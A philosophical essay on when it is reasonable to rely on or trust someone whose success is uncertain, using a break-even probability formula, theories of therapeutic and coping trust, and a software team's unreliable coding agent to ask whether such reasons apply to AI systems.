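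The team's estimate is also statistical. It comes from the agent's record, and nobody has looked at this particular job and found a reason why the agent will get it wrong. If Buchak is right, the team could lack the belief that the agent will fail even if its success rate were 2%. The team would then meet Holton's condition, but the condition is weak, since it would also let the manager plan her afternoon around an agent that succeeds 2% of the time. That would be silly, and she could object that the odds were terrible without believing anything about how the run would turn out.

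Another reply is that the team relies on the attempt and not on its success. The team expects the agent to work on the task and return some code by two o'clock, and may be 99% confident that it will. This fits a team that wants a first draft for an engineer to correct, but not the manager, who has booked a server to test finished code and would have no use for it if she had only an attempt.

Or perhaps the team is only *trying* the agent, as someone might ring a friend who is probably out. People can try things they expect to fail, and the patient would probably describe her treatment this way. She takes the drug in case it works, but she also makes a will and doesn't book a holiday for next summer. If she is only trying the drug, she isn't relying on a cure in Holton's sense, so her case is no objection to him and doesn't show that anyone can rely on an outcome with a 10% chance. This reply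 works for a single run that nothing else depends on, but once the manager starts to arrange other people's time around the result, she is doing more than trying.

### Full and partial reliance

Jane and the patient both let an unlikely outcome affect what they do without treating it as settled. Schulz argues in *Partial Reliance* (2021) that this partial reliance is a kind of reliance in its own right, and that philosophers have overlooked it because they ask only whether someone relies on a claim, not how much.

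Someone who relies fully on her lottery ticket losing will throw it away, but someone who is 99.99% sure it will lose, and relies on this only to that degree, will keep it until the draw. For Schulz, the degree of reliance matches the person's credence, so Jane, whose credence in rain is 0.4, relies on rain to degree 0.4 and on dry weather to degree 0.6. She might well take both an umbrella and sunglasses. If she were adopting both claims as premises, they would contradict each other, so Schulz reserves the word "premise" for full reliance.

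This distinction lets Schulz keep the knowledge norm without saying that Jane needs an excuse for taking the umbrella. The norm applies to full reliance, so a person should treat something as a fact only if she knows it. Partial reliance requires a proper credence, roughly one that matches how likely the claim is given everything the person knows. Jane hasn't broken the norm because she doesn't rely fully on rain.

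Schulz argues that degrees of reliance can differ within a single decision, so they aren't just differences between contexts. In Alonso's example, a climber would trust his weight to a doubtful rope on a small rock but not on a big one. One could say that he relies on the rope "partially" because he relies on it in only some situations. But when he considers the big rock, he treats its height as a fact while giving the rope's strength only a certain probability. His credence in the rope is the same on both rocks, and he climbs only the small one because a fall from the big one would be so much worse.

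Other philosophers have tried to explain Jane's behaviour without partial reliance:

- Hawthorne and Stanley say that she relies fully on a different claim, which is about the chance of rain.
- Jonathan Weisberg, who argues in *Knowledge in Action* (2013) that knowledge norms and decision theory are less at odds than critics suppose, thinks that a credence can sometimes amount to a belief about chances, and so to knowledge. When it doesn't, Jane has to know at least that it *may* rain. Her credence then determines how much weight this reason carries. Someone whose credence in rain was only 0.1 would have the same reason to take an umbrella, but it would probably be too weak to make her take one.
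- Sarah Moss, in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), holds that Jane's credence of 0.4 can itself be knowledge. Its content is then not the ordinary claim that it will rain but a set of probability spaces, which are mathematical objects that assign probabilities to possibilities.

Nobody can know something false, so Moss's view has to explain what it would mean for a credence of 0.4 to be true. Pavese (2020) explains in *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action* that Moss's answer is deliberately modest: for it to be true that rain is likely is simply for rain to be likely. Schulz finds it simpler to do without the new kind of content. On Schulz's account, Jane has a graded attitude to the plain claim that it will rain, and she could have that attitude even if she had never thought about probability.

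For the team, the differences between these views matter less than what they share. Under all of them, the team can run the agent on a well-founded credence of 40% that it will succeed, but is at fault if it picked the number because it sounded about right. Schulz explicitly requires a credence to be "knowledge-like" before it enters the calculation, whereas some decision theorists think any coherent set of credences is good enough to act on. Being knowledge-like means, among other things, not being right by luck. Suppose the team misread a table and took its 40% from another company's agent, and its own agent happened to have the same success rate. The team's decisions would come out well for now, but the same carelessness could easily have given it 80%.

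### The break-even probability

A proper credence still doesn't tell the team whether to go ahead. That depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let *p* be the probability of success, *B* the gain if the team relies on the agent and it succeeds, and *L* the loss if the team relies on it and it fails. Count not relying as zero, so that gains and losses are measured against whatever the team would otherwise have done. The expected value of relying is then

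*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Relying is better than not relying when this is above zero, which means that *pB* must be greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*L* + *B*) > *L*, and so the team should rely on the agent when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

Only the ratio of loss to gain affects the result:

| Loss compared with gain | Probability of success needed | Highest tolerable rate of failure |
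|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 9 times as large | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 99 times as large | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

Suppose Jane loses one unit of value by carrying an umbrella and five by getting soaked. If it rains, the umbrella saves her four units, and if it stays dry, she loses one. Her break-even probability of rain is 1/5, so she should take the umbrella at a credence of 0.4 and leave it at home at 0.1, as Weisberg thought. The patient's threshold is far lower. If the treatment would shorten her life by a month if it failed and extend it by ten years if it worked, she should accept any chance of success above 1/121, or about 0.8%. The basketball players have nothing to lose by planning on success, so their threshold is zero.

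The same agent can be worth relying on for one job but not another. If a run costs £5 and success saves £200 of an engineer's time, the team gains £195 or loses £5, so the agent needs only a 2.5% chance of success, ignoring the cost of checking the result. An agent with a 40% chance is worth running whenever the loss from failure is less than two-thirds of the gain from success, as it is here. A promise to the client might risk £9,000 to gain £1,000, which requires a 90% chance of success. The agent alone falls far short of that, but with an engineer on standby the chance of having the code by Friday is 97%, and the promise is worth £700 on average, before paying the engineer. If failure would instead lose the team £99,000 of the client's business, the same promise would lose £2,000 on average.

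MacFarlane uses a plank to show why belief can't determine when reliance is sensible. Sam believes he can walk across the plank to reach his lunch on the far side of a ditch. Crossing is sensible if the ditch is shallow but not if it is a hundred metres deep, although he believes the same thing about the plank in both cases. MacFarlane gives lunch a value of 1, going without it or falling into the shallow ditch −1, and falling into the chasm −1,000. If Sam is 99% confident, crossing is worth 0.98 over the ditch and −9.01 over the chasm, while staying put is worth −1. At 99.9%, he should cross both. Compared with staying put, Sam gains 2 by crossing the chasm safely and loses 999 by falling, so the formula gives a confidence threshold for crossing of 999/1001, or about 99.8%.

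The formula has its own difficulties. Alonso raises a common objection to theories of this kind, which is that people often lack the time and energy to assign all the probabilities and values. It is partly to avoid such calculations that the manager accepts that the code will be ready. But she can't forget about the odds altogether. If someone invites the client to watch the two o'clock test, her plan suddenly has a different ratio of loss to gain, and she needs to notice. MacFarlane compares this to sitting beside a teenager who is learning to drive. The parent has handed over the controls but must be ready to take them back, which isn't much of a rest. The comparison seems a little unfair to the manager, who only has to watch for changes in what depends on the code, and doesn't have to rework the sums every time she sends an email. (The formula also counts only the losses that the team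 puts into it, and these may not include harm to other people.)

### High stakes and the return of knowledge

As the possible loss grows, the probability that the formula requires approaches 1, and the formula begins to resemble the knowledge norm. Hawthorne and Stanley give a reason to think the two often coincide in practice. They say that in ordinary life there is no easy way to become almost certain where a restaurant is without coming to know where it is. If so, someone who needs to be 99% sure of something will usually need to know it.

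Lotteries and machines with long records are exceptions. A system that has completed 9,990 of its last 10,000 tasks has about a 99.9% chance of completing the next one, if the next one is similar, but nobody knows that it will. Under the formula, the team may rely on such a system even if it would lose 99 times as much from a failure as it would gain from a success. Under the knowledge norm, the team may not treat success as a fact, but it may act on the known chance. If the possible loss rises to 2,000 times the gain, a team that remembers the 0.1% chance of failure will reconsider, while a team that treats success as known may not.

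It takes many trials to gather evidence for such high figures. A system that fails one time in a hundred still has about a 5% chance of completing 299 tasks without a mistake. A team that wants reasonable assurance that its agent is more than 99% reliable therefore needs about 300 successes in a row, on tasks like those the agent will face.

At extreme stakes, the knowledge norm can be the more permissive of the two. Hawthorne and Stanley assign probability 1 to whatever a person knows, which removes the chance of loss from the calculation. Someone who knows an everyday fact should then bet on it at any odds, even if she would win a penny and risk everything she owns. They see the problem and suggest two responses. The first is that knowledge depends on the stakes, so a person can stop knowing something when the stakes rise. The second is that taking the bet would be correct but would reveal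 a bad habit, because someone who bets everything whenever she knows something will eventually do so when she only thinks she knows. If knowledge does depend on the stakes, the norm loses much of its independence, since one has to work out what is at risk before one can say what is known. Schulz avoids the issue by assuming low stakes throughout.

Belief, like knowledge, is an unreliable guide to when to rely on something. The team can sensibly rely on something it doubts, and people can also sensibly decline to rely on things they believe. In a case that MacFarlane takes from David Owens, a woman has heard all her life, from several sources, that her ancestors were slaveholders. She believes it and is ashamed of it. She is then offered a bet in which she wins $1 if it is true and pays $100 if it is not. By the formula, she needs a credence above 100/101, or just over 99%, to accept, and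 she may reasonably turn the bet down.

### When the probability itself is uncertain

So far the team has known its agent's success rate. Now suppose the team has a new kind of task. The agent succeeded on 20% of one set of somewhat similar tasks and 70% of another, and the team can't tell which set the new task resembles more. It can only say that the probability of success is between 0.2 and 0.7.

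A range like this is often enough to decide. If the break-even probability is below 0.2 (a loss of less than a quarter of the gain), the team should rely on the agent wherever in the range the true probability lies. If it is above 0.7 (a loss of more than 7/3 of the gain), the team should not. Jane's threshold was 0.2, so even with a range this wide she would have little reason to leave her umbrella behind.

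Between those limits, the decision can depend on how the team handles its uncertainty. Suppose the team would gain £300 from success and lose £200 from failure, so it breaks even at a 0.4 probability of success. Relying on the agent loses £100 on average if the true probability is 0.2 and gains £150 if it is 0.7. A cautious team that judges each option by its worst expected result will not use the agent, because not using it loses nothing. A team that takes the middle of the range, 0.45, expects to gain £25 and will use it. A team that wants to limit its regret will also use it, because it might lose £100 by relying on the agent but miss out on £150 by not relying on it. If the gain and loss were £200 each, all three teams would decide against using the agent.

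None of these policies is obviously right. The midpoint is convenient, but nothing in the team's evidence favours it. If the team thought the new task equally likely to resemble either set, it would have a definite credence of 0.45 rather than a range. Judging by the worst case protects the team from a bad agent, but it ignores the top of the range, so a cautious team would turn down the agent even if the range were 0.2 to 0.99.

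Schulz briefly allows that an imprecise credence may be the right response when a probability is too hard to work out, but Schulz's norms don't specify which decision rule to use with it. Moss's view can easily describe the team's state, since a set of probability spaces can include every space that gives success a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Hawthorne and Stanley could say that the team knows the chance is at least 0.2 and may reason from that. All of them would presumably object if the team chose a number from the range because it gave the answer the manager wanted.

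The team may also be able to narrow the range before it decides. If it gives the agent twenty trial tasks of the new kind, it should expect about four successes if the true rate is 0.2 and about fourteen if it is 0.7, so the results will usually show which end of the range is closer to the truth. Whether the trial is worth running depends on the break-even probability. The results could change the team's decision if that probability is 0.4, but not if it is 0.05 or 0.95, unless the team's original range was wrong.

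## Practical reasons for trusting someone one doubts

The break-even formula weighs what a person gains if someone proves reliable against what she loses if he doesn't. It leaves out other reasons people sometimes have for trusting someone. In an example from Holton, a woman who runs a small shop discovers that her new employee has a recent conviction for petty theft. She has to decide whether to leave him in charge of the till. Holton thinks she can decide to trust him without believing that he is trustworthy, perhaps because trusting him is the best way to draw him back into the moral community.

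Suppose that leaving him at the till for a day saves her £60 worth of time, and that she would lose £240 if he emptied it. By the formula, she needs to be 80% confident that he will be honest. She is only 70% confident, so she would lose £30 on average. Her hope of reforming him could change the answer in two ways. Her trust might make him more likely to be honest, and if it raises the chance to 85%, she gains £15 on average. She might also value his return to an honest life for its own sake. If her chance of bringing that about is worth more than £30 to her, she should leave him at the till even if her trust makes him no more likely to be honest today.

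The first effect is partly a matter of evidence. If people tend to respond well to trust, her decision to trust him gives her a reason to expect honesty, much as James's friendly man had a reason to expect his new acquaintance to like him. The value she places on his reform, by contrast, is not evidence about whether the money will be there at closing time. Philosophers disagree about whether that value can be a reason to trust him or only a reason to hand over the till.

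### Reasons that are not evidence

Trust like the shopkeeper's is called therapeutic trust. The idea goes back to H. J. N. Horsburgh's 1960 article *The Ethics of Trust*, and Karen Jones later defined it as trust "undertaken with the aim of bringing about trustworthiness". Parents do something similar when they leave an irresponsible teenager alone in the house, hoping she will live up to their idea of who she could become. Frost-Arnold adds coping trust and corrective trust, two other kinds that people can choose for practical reasons.

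Coping trust makes life simpler or less worrying for the person who trusts. A patient facing a minor procedure hardly knows her doctor and has read that oversight of doctors in her area is lax. She could investigate the doctor's record, but that would take time and make her more anxious, so she decides to trust the doctor and plans her recovery on that basis. She doesn't expect her trust to make the doctor more careful.

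Frost-Arnold recommends this only when betrayal would do little harm, and an example in Morin-Martel's *Full-Blooded Trust as a Respectful Attitude* illustrates why that restriction matters. A nervous patient trusts a doctor they have just met with a risky operation, because the alternative is too frightening. This patient may gain even more peace of mind than the first one. But if there is time to check the doctor's record, a few days of worry seem worth accepting to learn something that could save the patient's life.

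Corrective trust is meant to make up for the truster's own prejudice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker says a speaker suffers a testimonial injustice when a hearer gives her less credibility because of a prejudice about people like her. One of Fricker's examples comes from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, in which Herbert Greenleaf searches for his missing son, Dickie. Marge, Dickie's girlfriend, rightly suspects Dickie's friend Ripley, but Greenleaf dismisses her suspicions as female intuition. Frost-Arnold thinks that if Greenleaf noticed his sexism, he should choose to trust Marge and plan the search on the premise that she is right.

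Greenleaf has a moral reason to trust Marge, because he would wrong her by dismissing her again. One could object that he would only be correcting a mistake, as someone does when she adds two kilos because her bathroom scales read two kilos light, and that this doesn't require trust. Frost-Arnold agrees that people often have this kind of reason for corrective trust, but points out that a man who has only begun to notice his sexism can't tell how far it distorts his judgment. He also can't wait to find out, since his son may be in danger.

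Even so, he knows which way he is likely to be wrong, which is evidence that Marge deserves more credit than he has been giving her. He needs the moral reason only to trust her further than that evidence supports. That reason can also be outweighed. Frost-Arnold accepts that a hearer sometimes shouldn't trust a speaker, even when this does her an injustice, because trusting her would do greater harm.

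People also trust because they have no better option. Carter imagines a dog owner who has just moved to a new city and has to go away for the weekend to keep her job. The kennels are full, so she asks the only person she knows, a teenager in the flat below, to look after the dog. Paul Faulkner, in *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, would call this mere reliance if she had no choice. Carter calls it trust, but not therapeutic trust, because she only wants someone to feed and walk the dog. Either way, the formula compares relying on the teenager with her other options, which are terrible. Like the climber with the old rope, she can reasonably accept a chance that she would turn down if she had a better one.

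Finally, some reasons come from the relationship between the two people. In *The Reasons of Trust*, Hieronymi (2008) mentions the thought that friends should trust one another, the demands of being a parent or teacher, and the wish not to hurt someone's feelings. Faulkner describes a husband in the middle of a messy divorce who waits for his wife where they agreed to meet for a drink. She has been so unreliable that he has no confidence she will come, though he doesn't believe she won't. He waits because he feels he ought to trust her.

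Faulkner thinks there is a norm behind this feeling. Other things being equal, when people can choose to trust someone, they should, and they should presume that the other person will see their dependence as a reason to come through. His evidence is that people resent others for breaking the norm. The shopkeeper's employee might resent a security camera pointed at the till, even while understanding why the shopkeeper put it there. But Faulkner doesn't think the shopkeeper would be irrational to install it, so the norm still allows her to protect her money.

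### Is it really trust?

Hieronymi accepts that considerations like these can be good reasons to act, but denies that they are reasons to trust, because full-fledged trust includes belief. Someone who hands over something valuable despite her doubts is only entrusting it.

Holton's student in the circle might ask herself whether her classmates will catch her, conclude that they will, and let herself fall. If she is still afraid, she can dismiss the fear as irrational, like a fear of the dark. Or she might be unable to answer the question and fall anyway, to build trust within the group. Her fear would then be reasonable, and she could only tell herself that falling was worth the risk.

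The main argument can be put in four steps:

1. A person trusts someone to do something only to the extent that she believes he will do it.
2. She can believe this only for reasons that she takes to bear on whether it is true.
3. The value of trusting him has no bearing on whether he will do it.
4. Therefore the value of trusting him cannot be her reason for trusting him.

Hieronymi supports the second step with an account of what it is to be convinced by a reason. People come to believe something by settling whether it is true. If the shopkeeper becomes convinced that trust would do her employee good, she has settled a different question, whether it would be good to trust him. She may then decide to leave him at the till, but that won't make her believe he won't take the money. Hieronymi concludes that the more a person needs such reasons to make up for a lack of confidence, the less she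 trusts.

The first step is the controversial one, and Hieronymi defends it by comparing two people who each tell a friend a secret. One fully believes that her friend will keep it. The other has doubts but tells her friend anyway, perhaps to build trust between them. Both friends reveal the secret, in the same circumstances and for the same reasons, and both friends think they were fully trusted. The confident person seems to have suffered the greater betrayal, because her secret is out and she has also lost her faith in her friend. The doubter can console herself that she knowingly took the risk. Hieronymi thinks that if the harm and the wrong are the same in both cases, the betrayals must differ because the doubter trusted her friend less.

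A friend who keeps a secret may feel somewhat distrusted on learning that the person who shared it had doubts about them. If the friend thinks the doubts were reasonable, they may welcome having been told anyway, but otherwise they may see it as a high-handed attempt to build trust.

Marušić reaches a similar conclusion in *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*. People rely on others for practical reasons but don't seem to trust them for such reasons, and Marušić explains this by separating trust from reliance. Reliance is a matter of action, and people often act for practical reasons. Trust is a belief, held from the participant stance, and can be a person's reason for relying on someone. On this view, the shopkeeper can have excellent reasons to rely on an employee she doubts, but she doesn't yet trust him. Kelsall separates the two on different grounds, arguing that if trust were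 reliance, we could not explain how people come to trust again after a betrayal.

Morin-Martel leaves open whether trust always requires belief, but argues that trust without it lacks something of moral value. The argument uses Stephen Darwall's distinction between recognition respect, which people owe to everyone as moral agents, and appraisal respect, which a person earns through character or conduct. Someone who believes that a friend is trustworthy thinks well of her, and so shows her appraisal respect. That is why it hurts when a close friend won't confide in us. Therapeutic trust may have good results, but it doesn't pay the employee this compliment. (Belief doesn't guarantee respect of both kinds. In another of Morin-Martel's examples, a man trusts his sister to look after their ageing parents because he thinks that women are naturally caring, and never asks whether she wants to do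 it.)

### What survives the replies

Carter answers the argument about secrets by supposing that the confident person's belief is total but completely irrational. The confident person might feel more betrayed than the doubter, but Carter denies that an irrational belief could make the betrayal itself worse. Hieronymi could perhaps reply that only reasonable confidence counts. But Carter also argues that even if the severity of a betrayal varies with belief, trust may not, because belief may be only one part of trust. Someone who doubts a friend might show more of another part, such as a feeling that makes her unwilling to check up on the friend.

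The complaint about not being fully trusted doesn't settle much either. Carter points out that a teenager who learns that an adult had doubts could just as naturally say, "you must have really trusted me!" Frost-Arnold made much the same point about the friend in the restaurant. The more natural response probably depends on whether the doubts were deserved. The shopkeeper's employee knows he has a criminal conviction, so he is more likely to be grateful than a friend of twenty years.

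These replies count against the first step of Hieronymi's argument but not the second or third. Frost-Arnold agrees with the second step, which is why she introduces acceptance. The third step needs only a small qualification, because the likely effect of trust on the employee's behaviour is evidence that he will be honest today, even though the value of his reform is not.

Hieronymi also concedes that "trust" has a more liberal sense, in which people trust to the extent that they risk betrayal. The argument therefore shows only that practical reasons can't produce the kind of trust that includes belief. The shopkeeper could still be right to hand over the till, and Hieronymi never denies this.

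*Trusting in order to inspire trustworthiness* (2020) takes a position in between. It argues that some well-known examples of therapeutic trust are really examples of entrusting, but that genuine cases exist. On this account, trusting someone means being confident enough in their trustworthiness to take certain risks on it. The confidence needed presumably depends on the risk. If the shopkeeper's trust makes her 85% confident of her employee's honesty, that is enough for a till with £240 in it. If the till held £1,200 and the saving were still £60, she would need to be about 95% confident.

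Hinchman rejects Hieronymi's account more completely in *Trust and Will*. Hinchman argues that a person can choose to trust someone without any evidence that he is trustworthy, as long as she has no good evidence that he is untrustworthy and would stop trusting him if she found some. A tourist can trust a stranger's directions this way. Hinchman even thinks that someone who relies on a person because the evidence favours it is relying on her own judgment and not on the person.

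This helps the tourist more than the shopkeeper, because a recent conviction for theft looks like good evidence of untrustworthiness. Frost-Arnold is more permissive and rules out trust only when the evidence against it is overwhelming, as when a known con artist offers to invest one's retirement savings. One conviction for petty theft is much weaker evidence, so on this view the shopkeeper can still choose to trust.

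### When the other person learns the motive

If the employee will respond only to real trust, it matters in practice whether the shopkeeper really trusts him. The essayist Montaigne gave a servant full, unsupervised charge of his purse. He reasoned that the servant could cheat him just as easily if Montaigne kept accounts, and that such reckless trust would oblige anyone but a devil to be honest. The social scientist Jon Elster cites the case in arguing that trustworthiness is essentially a by-product, meaning that people can't bring it about by acting only for that purpose.

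Faulkner suggests that the servant feels an obligation because he takes the purse as a sign that Montaigne presumes he is honest. If he found out that Montaigne had handed it over simply to make him behave, he would take it as a sign that Montaigne doubted his honesty, and he would no longer feel obliged.

This seems to be a problem for therapeutic trust, which has exactly this motive. Pretending to be confident is a poor solution because, as Frost-Arnold argues, following the philosopher Victoria McGeer, a person who sees through the pretence loses the incentive that the trust was supposed to give him. But in Frost-Arnold's view, a shopkeeper who really plans her afternoon on the premise that her employee is honest shows him that she thinks he could be honest.

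Elster's claim is about actions with only one motive, and the shopkeeper may have several. She may also want an afternoon away from the till, or think her employee deserves another chance. She doesn't have to hide her doubts, either. She can tell him she knows about the conviction and thinks he can do the job honestly. Both statements are true if she is 70% confident, and the second gives him something to live up to. But she needs some confidence in him. If she thought he would almost certainly steal, she couldn't sincerely say she trusted him to be honest, and he might well notice.

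Precautions can also undermine the effect. Faulkner says that if the employee leaves the money alone only because he thinks he is on camera, he behaves as a trustworthy person would but isn't being trustworthy. The shopkeeper also learns little about what he would do without the camera. Insuring the till, as Carter's parent insured the car, would limit her losses without giving him another reason to be honest.

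### Telling good trust from reckless trust

A good motive isn't enough to make trust sensible. Carter objects that Frost-Arnold's account can't explain why some therapeutic trust is good and some is plainly bad. Suppose someone lends her car to a teenager she knows has a patchy record, and she only wants it back undamaged. She has chosen badly, though the same loan might be a good idea if she wanted to build trust with him. Frost-Arnold could correctly answer that a lender who wants to build trust has a practical reason that the first lender lacks, but this doesn't explain why one lender with that aim can go about it much better than another.

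Jones proposed that therapeutic trust differs from ordinary trust in the attitude behind it. A person who asks a reliable friend to look after her house is optimistic that the friend will do it. If she asks her 16-year-old nephew, hoping to make him more responsible, she may not be optimistic, but she thinks he *ought* to do it. This explains why she could feel let down by him even though she doubted him all along.

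Carter has three objections. The first is a case in which a chief executive gives a junior employee an enormous responsibility, hoping it will create trust between them and lead to a romance. The executive knows the job is more than one could reasonably expect of the employee, and so doesn't think the employee ought to succeed. Carter still counts this as therapeutic trust, despite the bad motive.

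In the second case, which concerns ordinary trust, someone is drowning, and a person with a sore arm trusts a strong, reliable friend to throw a life vest. She thinks the friend ought to throw it, but she isn't trying to improve the friend's character. Jones might reply that the person with the sore arm is also optimistic, unlike the nephew's aunt.

The third objection is that therapeutic trust can be optimistic. Carter draws on psychological research that treats optimism as a habit of attending to the good features of a situation. A stranded driver who concentrates on how to reach the nearest petrol station can be optimistic in this sense without believing that she will be rescued. Similarly, the aunt can dwell on the times her nephew did better than she expected without believing that he will look after the house.

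Jones could dispute the case of the executive, which isn't therapeutic trust by Jones's own definition because the executive wants a relationship, not a more trustworthy employee. But the other two objections suggest that neither the "ought" nor a lack of optimism reliably identifies therapeutic trust. In any case, believing that the nephew ought to look after the house doesn't help determine whether his aunt should ask him.

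### Carter's account

Carter starts from the aim of trust and asks what it takes to achieve it skilfully, using an archery analogy from Ernest Sosa's work in the theory of knowledge. A shot can hit the target, it can be skilful, and it can hit the target *because* it was skilful. A skilful shot may still miss, and wind may carry a bad one to the target. Ordinary trust achieves its aim when the other person takes care of what was entrusted to them.

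Ordinary trust also tends to strengthen relationships, but only as a side effect. In what Carter calls overriding therapeutic trust, wanting the task done wouldn't be enough to make the person take the risk. She also wants to build trust, and to build it *through* successful trust. The aunt can therefore fail in three ways. Her nephew might hold a party at which guests steal things from the house. He might look after the house perfectly without growing closer to her. Or he might look after it and come to trust her more, but only because he spent the weekend reading false stories about sacrifices she had made for him.

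Skill in this kind of trust is the ability to achieve its aim reliably enough in suitable conditions. A skilled archer can still miss in a gale, and Carter thinks that conditions can also be unsuitable for trust, as two cases about babysitting illustrate.

In both cases, someone needs a babysitter at short notice and chooses Diane, a troubled local teenager, in the hope of winning her trust and becoming a good influence on her. The first case lacks the condition Carter calls openness. Diane has recently been through a traumatic event and won't form a trusting relationship with anyone until she has worked through it. She looks after the children well, but this doesn't make her any more trusting. The second case lacks reciprocity. Diane is open to building trust in general but has a deep grudge against this person. She takes the job because she needs the money, does it well, and even becomes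 more trustworthy as a result, but no trust develops between the two of them.

Carter and Jones would judge the second case differently. On Jones's definition, the aim is to make someone more trustworthy, so trusting Diane has worked. For Carter it has failed, because it built no trust between Diane and the person who hired her. Carter's aim suits a parent or an aunt, but Holton's shopkeeper wants to draw her employee back into the moral community. She would probably be delighted if he stayed honest for the rest of his life, even if he still disliked her.

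Even when conditions are right, trust can be clumsy because the person entrusts too much or too little. The executive entrusts too much, and the employee will almost certainly fail. In Carter's opposite example, someone tries to build trust with a teenager by asking him to look after a small cactus for the weekend. The teenager will almost certainly succeed, but neither will think more of the other for it.

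Some invented figures show how the two mistakes compare. The chance of building trust through success is the chance that the person succeeds, multiplied by the chance that his success builds trust:

| Task | Chance of success | Chance that success builds trust | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking after a cactus | 99% | 2% | about 2% |
| Looking after a house | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| The executive's enormous job | 5% | 60% | 3% |

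The best task is therefore often one that the person might well fail at. As Carter points out, this makes therapeutic trust harder than ordinary trust, because it takes the same judgment and also a sense of what success will do for the relationship. It isn't clear how often a skilful person should expect to succeed. Carter says only that the standard of reliability varies between activities. For example, a good basketball player might need to make at least 70% of free throws, while the best batting averages in baseball are barely above 30%.

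The last column also leaves out what happens when the person fails. If looking after the house built trust 28% of the time but ended in a ruinous party 30% of the time, the aunt might do better to choose an easier task, such as watering the garden, even if it built less trust. She needs to use the break-even formula as well as Carter's account, counting a better relationship among the gains.

Carter's standards are for how good something is *as trust*, and are explicitly not moral. Someone could judge Diane's character and the difficulty of the job very well and still be wrong to hire her as a babysitter. The shopkeeper is risking her own £240, but if Diane fails as a babysitter, the children will suffer, and they have nothing to gain from her reform that would make up for that.

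## Whether those reasons apply to an AI system

The shopkeeper's new employee knows that she has trusted him with the till, and this may affect what he does with the money. Some of her reasons for trusting him depend on that response, so the software team can't assume they apply to its agent. Others depend only on her own circumstances, such as how little time she has, and the team may share those.

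### Trust meant to improve the agent

Therapeutic trust works through the other person's response to it. Jones describes a trustworthy person as someone who, when others count on her to do something, takes that as a reason to do it. Carter's conditions of openness and reciprocity likewise presuppose someone who could form a trusting relationship.

An AI system can improve after people have relied on it, but for a different reason. Suppose the agent's developer collects the code that customers rejected, along with their corrections, and uses it to train a new version that succeeds 50% of the time. The team helped by using the agent, which produced examples to learn from, but not by trusting it. A suspicious team that read every line would send the developer more corrections than a team that shipped the code unread, whereas the shopkeeper might spoil the effect of her trust by watching her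 employee on camera. The team may therefore have a reason to run an agent it doubts, either to improve it or to find out what it can do, as organisations do in pilot projects. This is also a reason to keep good records, but not to check the code any less.

The agent might also do better if its instructions include a sentence such as "we are counting on you". If tests showed that the sentence raised the success rate from 40% to 45%, the team should include it. But the agent would do just as well even if the team planned to check everything. Montaigne's servant, by contrast, would have stopped feeling obliged if he had learned that his master's confidence was a ploy.

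One proposal seems to bring AI systems closer to the servant. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, report that Chen attributes "trust-responsiveness" to such systems, meaning a disposition to prove reliable when others trust them. On this proposal, engineers produce it by making systems robust. But a well-built bridge also has this disposition, and it holds drivers up whether or not they trust it. Therapeutic trust requires a system that becomes more reliable *because* someone trusts it.

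The team could direct its therapeutic trust at the developer instead. A small supplier that has just won its first big customer may work harder to deserve the contract. This is trust in people, and it may lead to a better agent next year, but it doesn't make this afternoon's run more likely to succeed.

Reasons that come from a relationship mostly don't apply either. The husband who waits for his wife feels that he ought to trust her, and she could resent it if he didn't. Unless an AI system can be hurt or wronged, the team has no such reason to avoid asking for a second opinion on the system's work.

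### Limited attention and limited options

Coping trust requires much less of the party relied on, because its benefits go to the person who trusts. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2023), Nguyen explains that people need something like it because nobody has enough attention to question everything they depend on. A person walking along a pavement thinks about other things, but in a muddy field full of gopher holes she examines the ground before each step. Nguyen also describes a couple who share a shopping list on their phones. Whoever is in the shop buys what is on it, without wondering who added each item or whether it was a mistake.

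Neither the pavement nor the list has to respond to anyone's trust. So a manager with too many decisions to make can have the same reason to stop questioning an AI system as to stop questioning her calendar, namely that questioning takes effort. But that reason doesn't show that the system is good enough to go unquestioned.

Nguyen gives the example of novice climbers, many of whom can't stop worrying about the rope even though they know that modern ropes don't break in normal use. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has them repeatedly jump off from a little above their last anchor point, until falling bores them and they can concentrate on the climb. This training is sensible because they already had excellent evidence that the rope would hold. If a manager became equally relaxed about an agent that fails six times in ten, she would stop noticing its failures. Frost-Arnold restricts coping trust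 to cases where betrayal would do little harm, and that restriction applies here too.

Another risk is that software can change without its users knowing. Nguyen makes this point about search engines. A manager who had good reasons to stop questioning last month's version of an agent may not have those reasons for this month's version.

Having no better option can be a reason to rely on an AI system, just as it can with anything else, because it depends on what else the user could do. Nguyen quotes a manual that warns trail runners not to trust stiles and wooden bridges. Sometimes runners have nowhere else to step and must rely on the bridge anyway, but the manual tells them to slow down and find something to hold on to. A company with an urgent fault in a program that none of its staff understands might use a 40% agent for the same reason and with similar caution. It should first make sure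 that its other options, including waiting a week for a specialist, are worse.

### Prejudice against machines

Greenleaf should have trusted Marge more than he was inclined to, because he knew he was prejudiced. People can also be biased against software. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than human judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) mentions two possible causes: confidence in one's own ability and an assumption that the system's advice must be inferior.

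A doctor who noticed this tendency in herself would have some reason to follow a diagnostic program more often. But she wouldn't wrong the program by ignoring it, the way Greenleaf wronged Marge. She might wrong her patients by giving them worse care, but this moral reason to follow the program is only as strong as the evidence that it would have helped them.

She can't assume that she is too sceptical, either. Raees and Papangelis also discuss the opposite mistake, automation bias, in which people accept a system's advice because they think it superior. The doctor needs to look at her own record. If she had rejected 30 correct suggestions in her last 100 cases and accepted only two wrong ones, she would have good grounds for following the program more. But that record would be ordinary evidence about her and the program, and she wouldn't need a special kind of trust to act on it.

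### Whether anyone can trust an AI system

All this assumes that it makes sense to talk about trusting software, which many philosophers deny. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Joshua Hatherley argues that software can't be trusted because it can't bear obligations, in addition to lacking goodwill. If a diagnostic program misses a disease and the patient dies, people will blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, but blaming the program would be misguided. Hatherley concludes that we can't trust an AI system, just as we can't trust the sun to rise.

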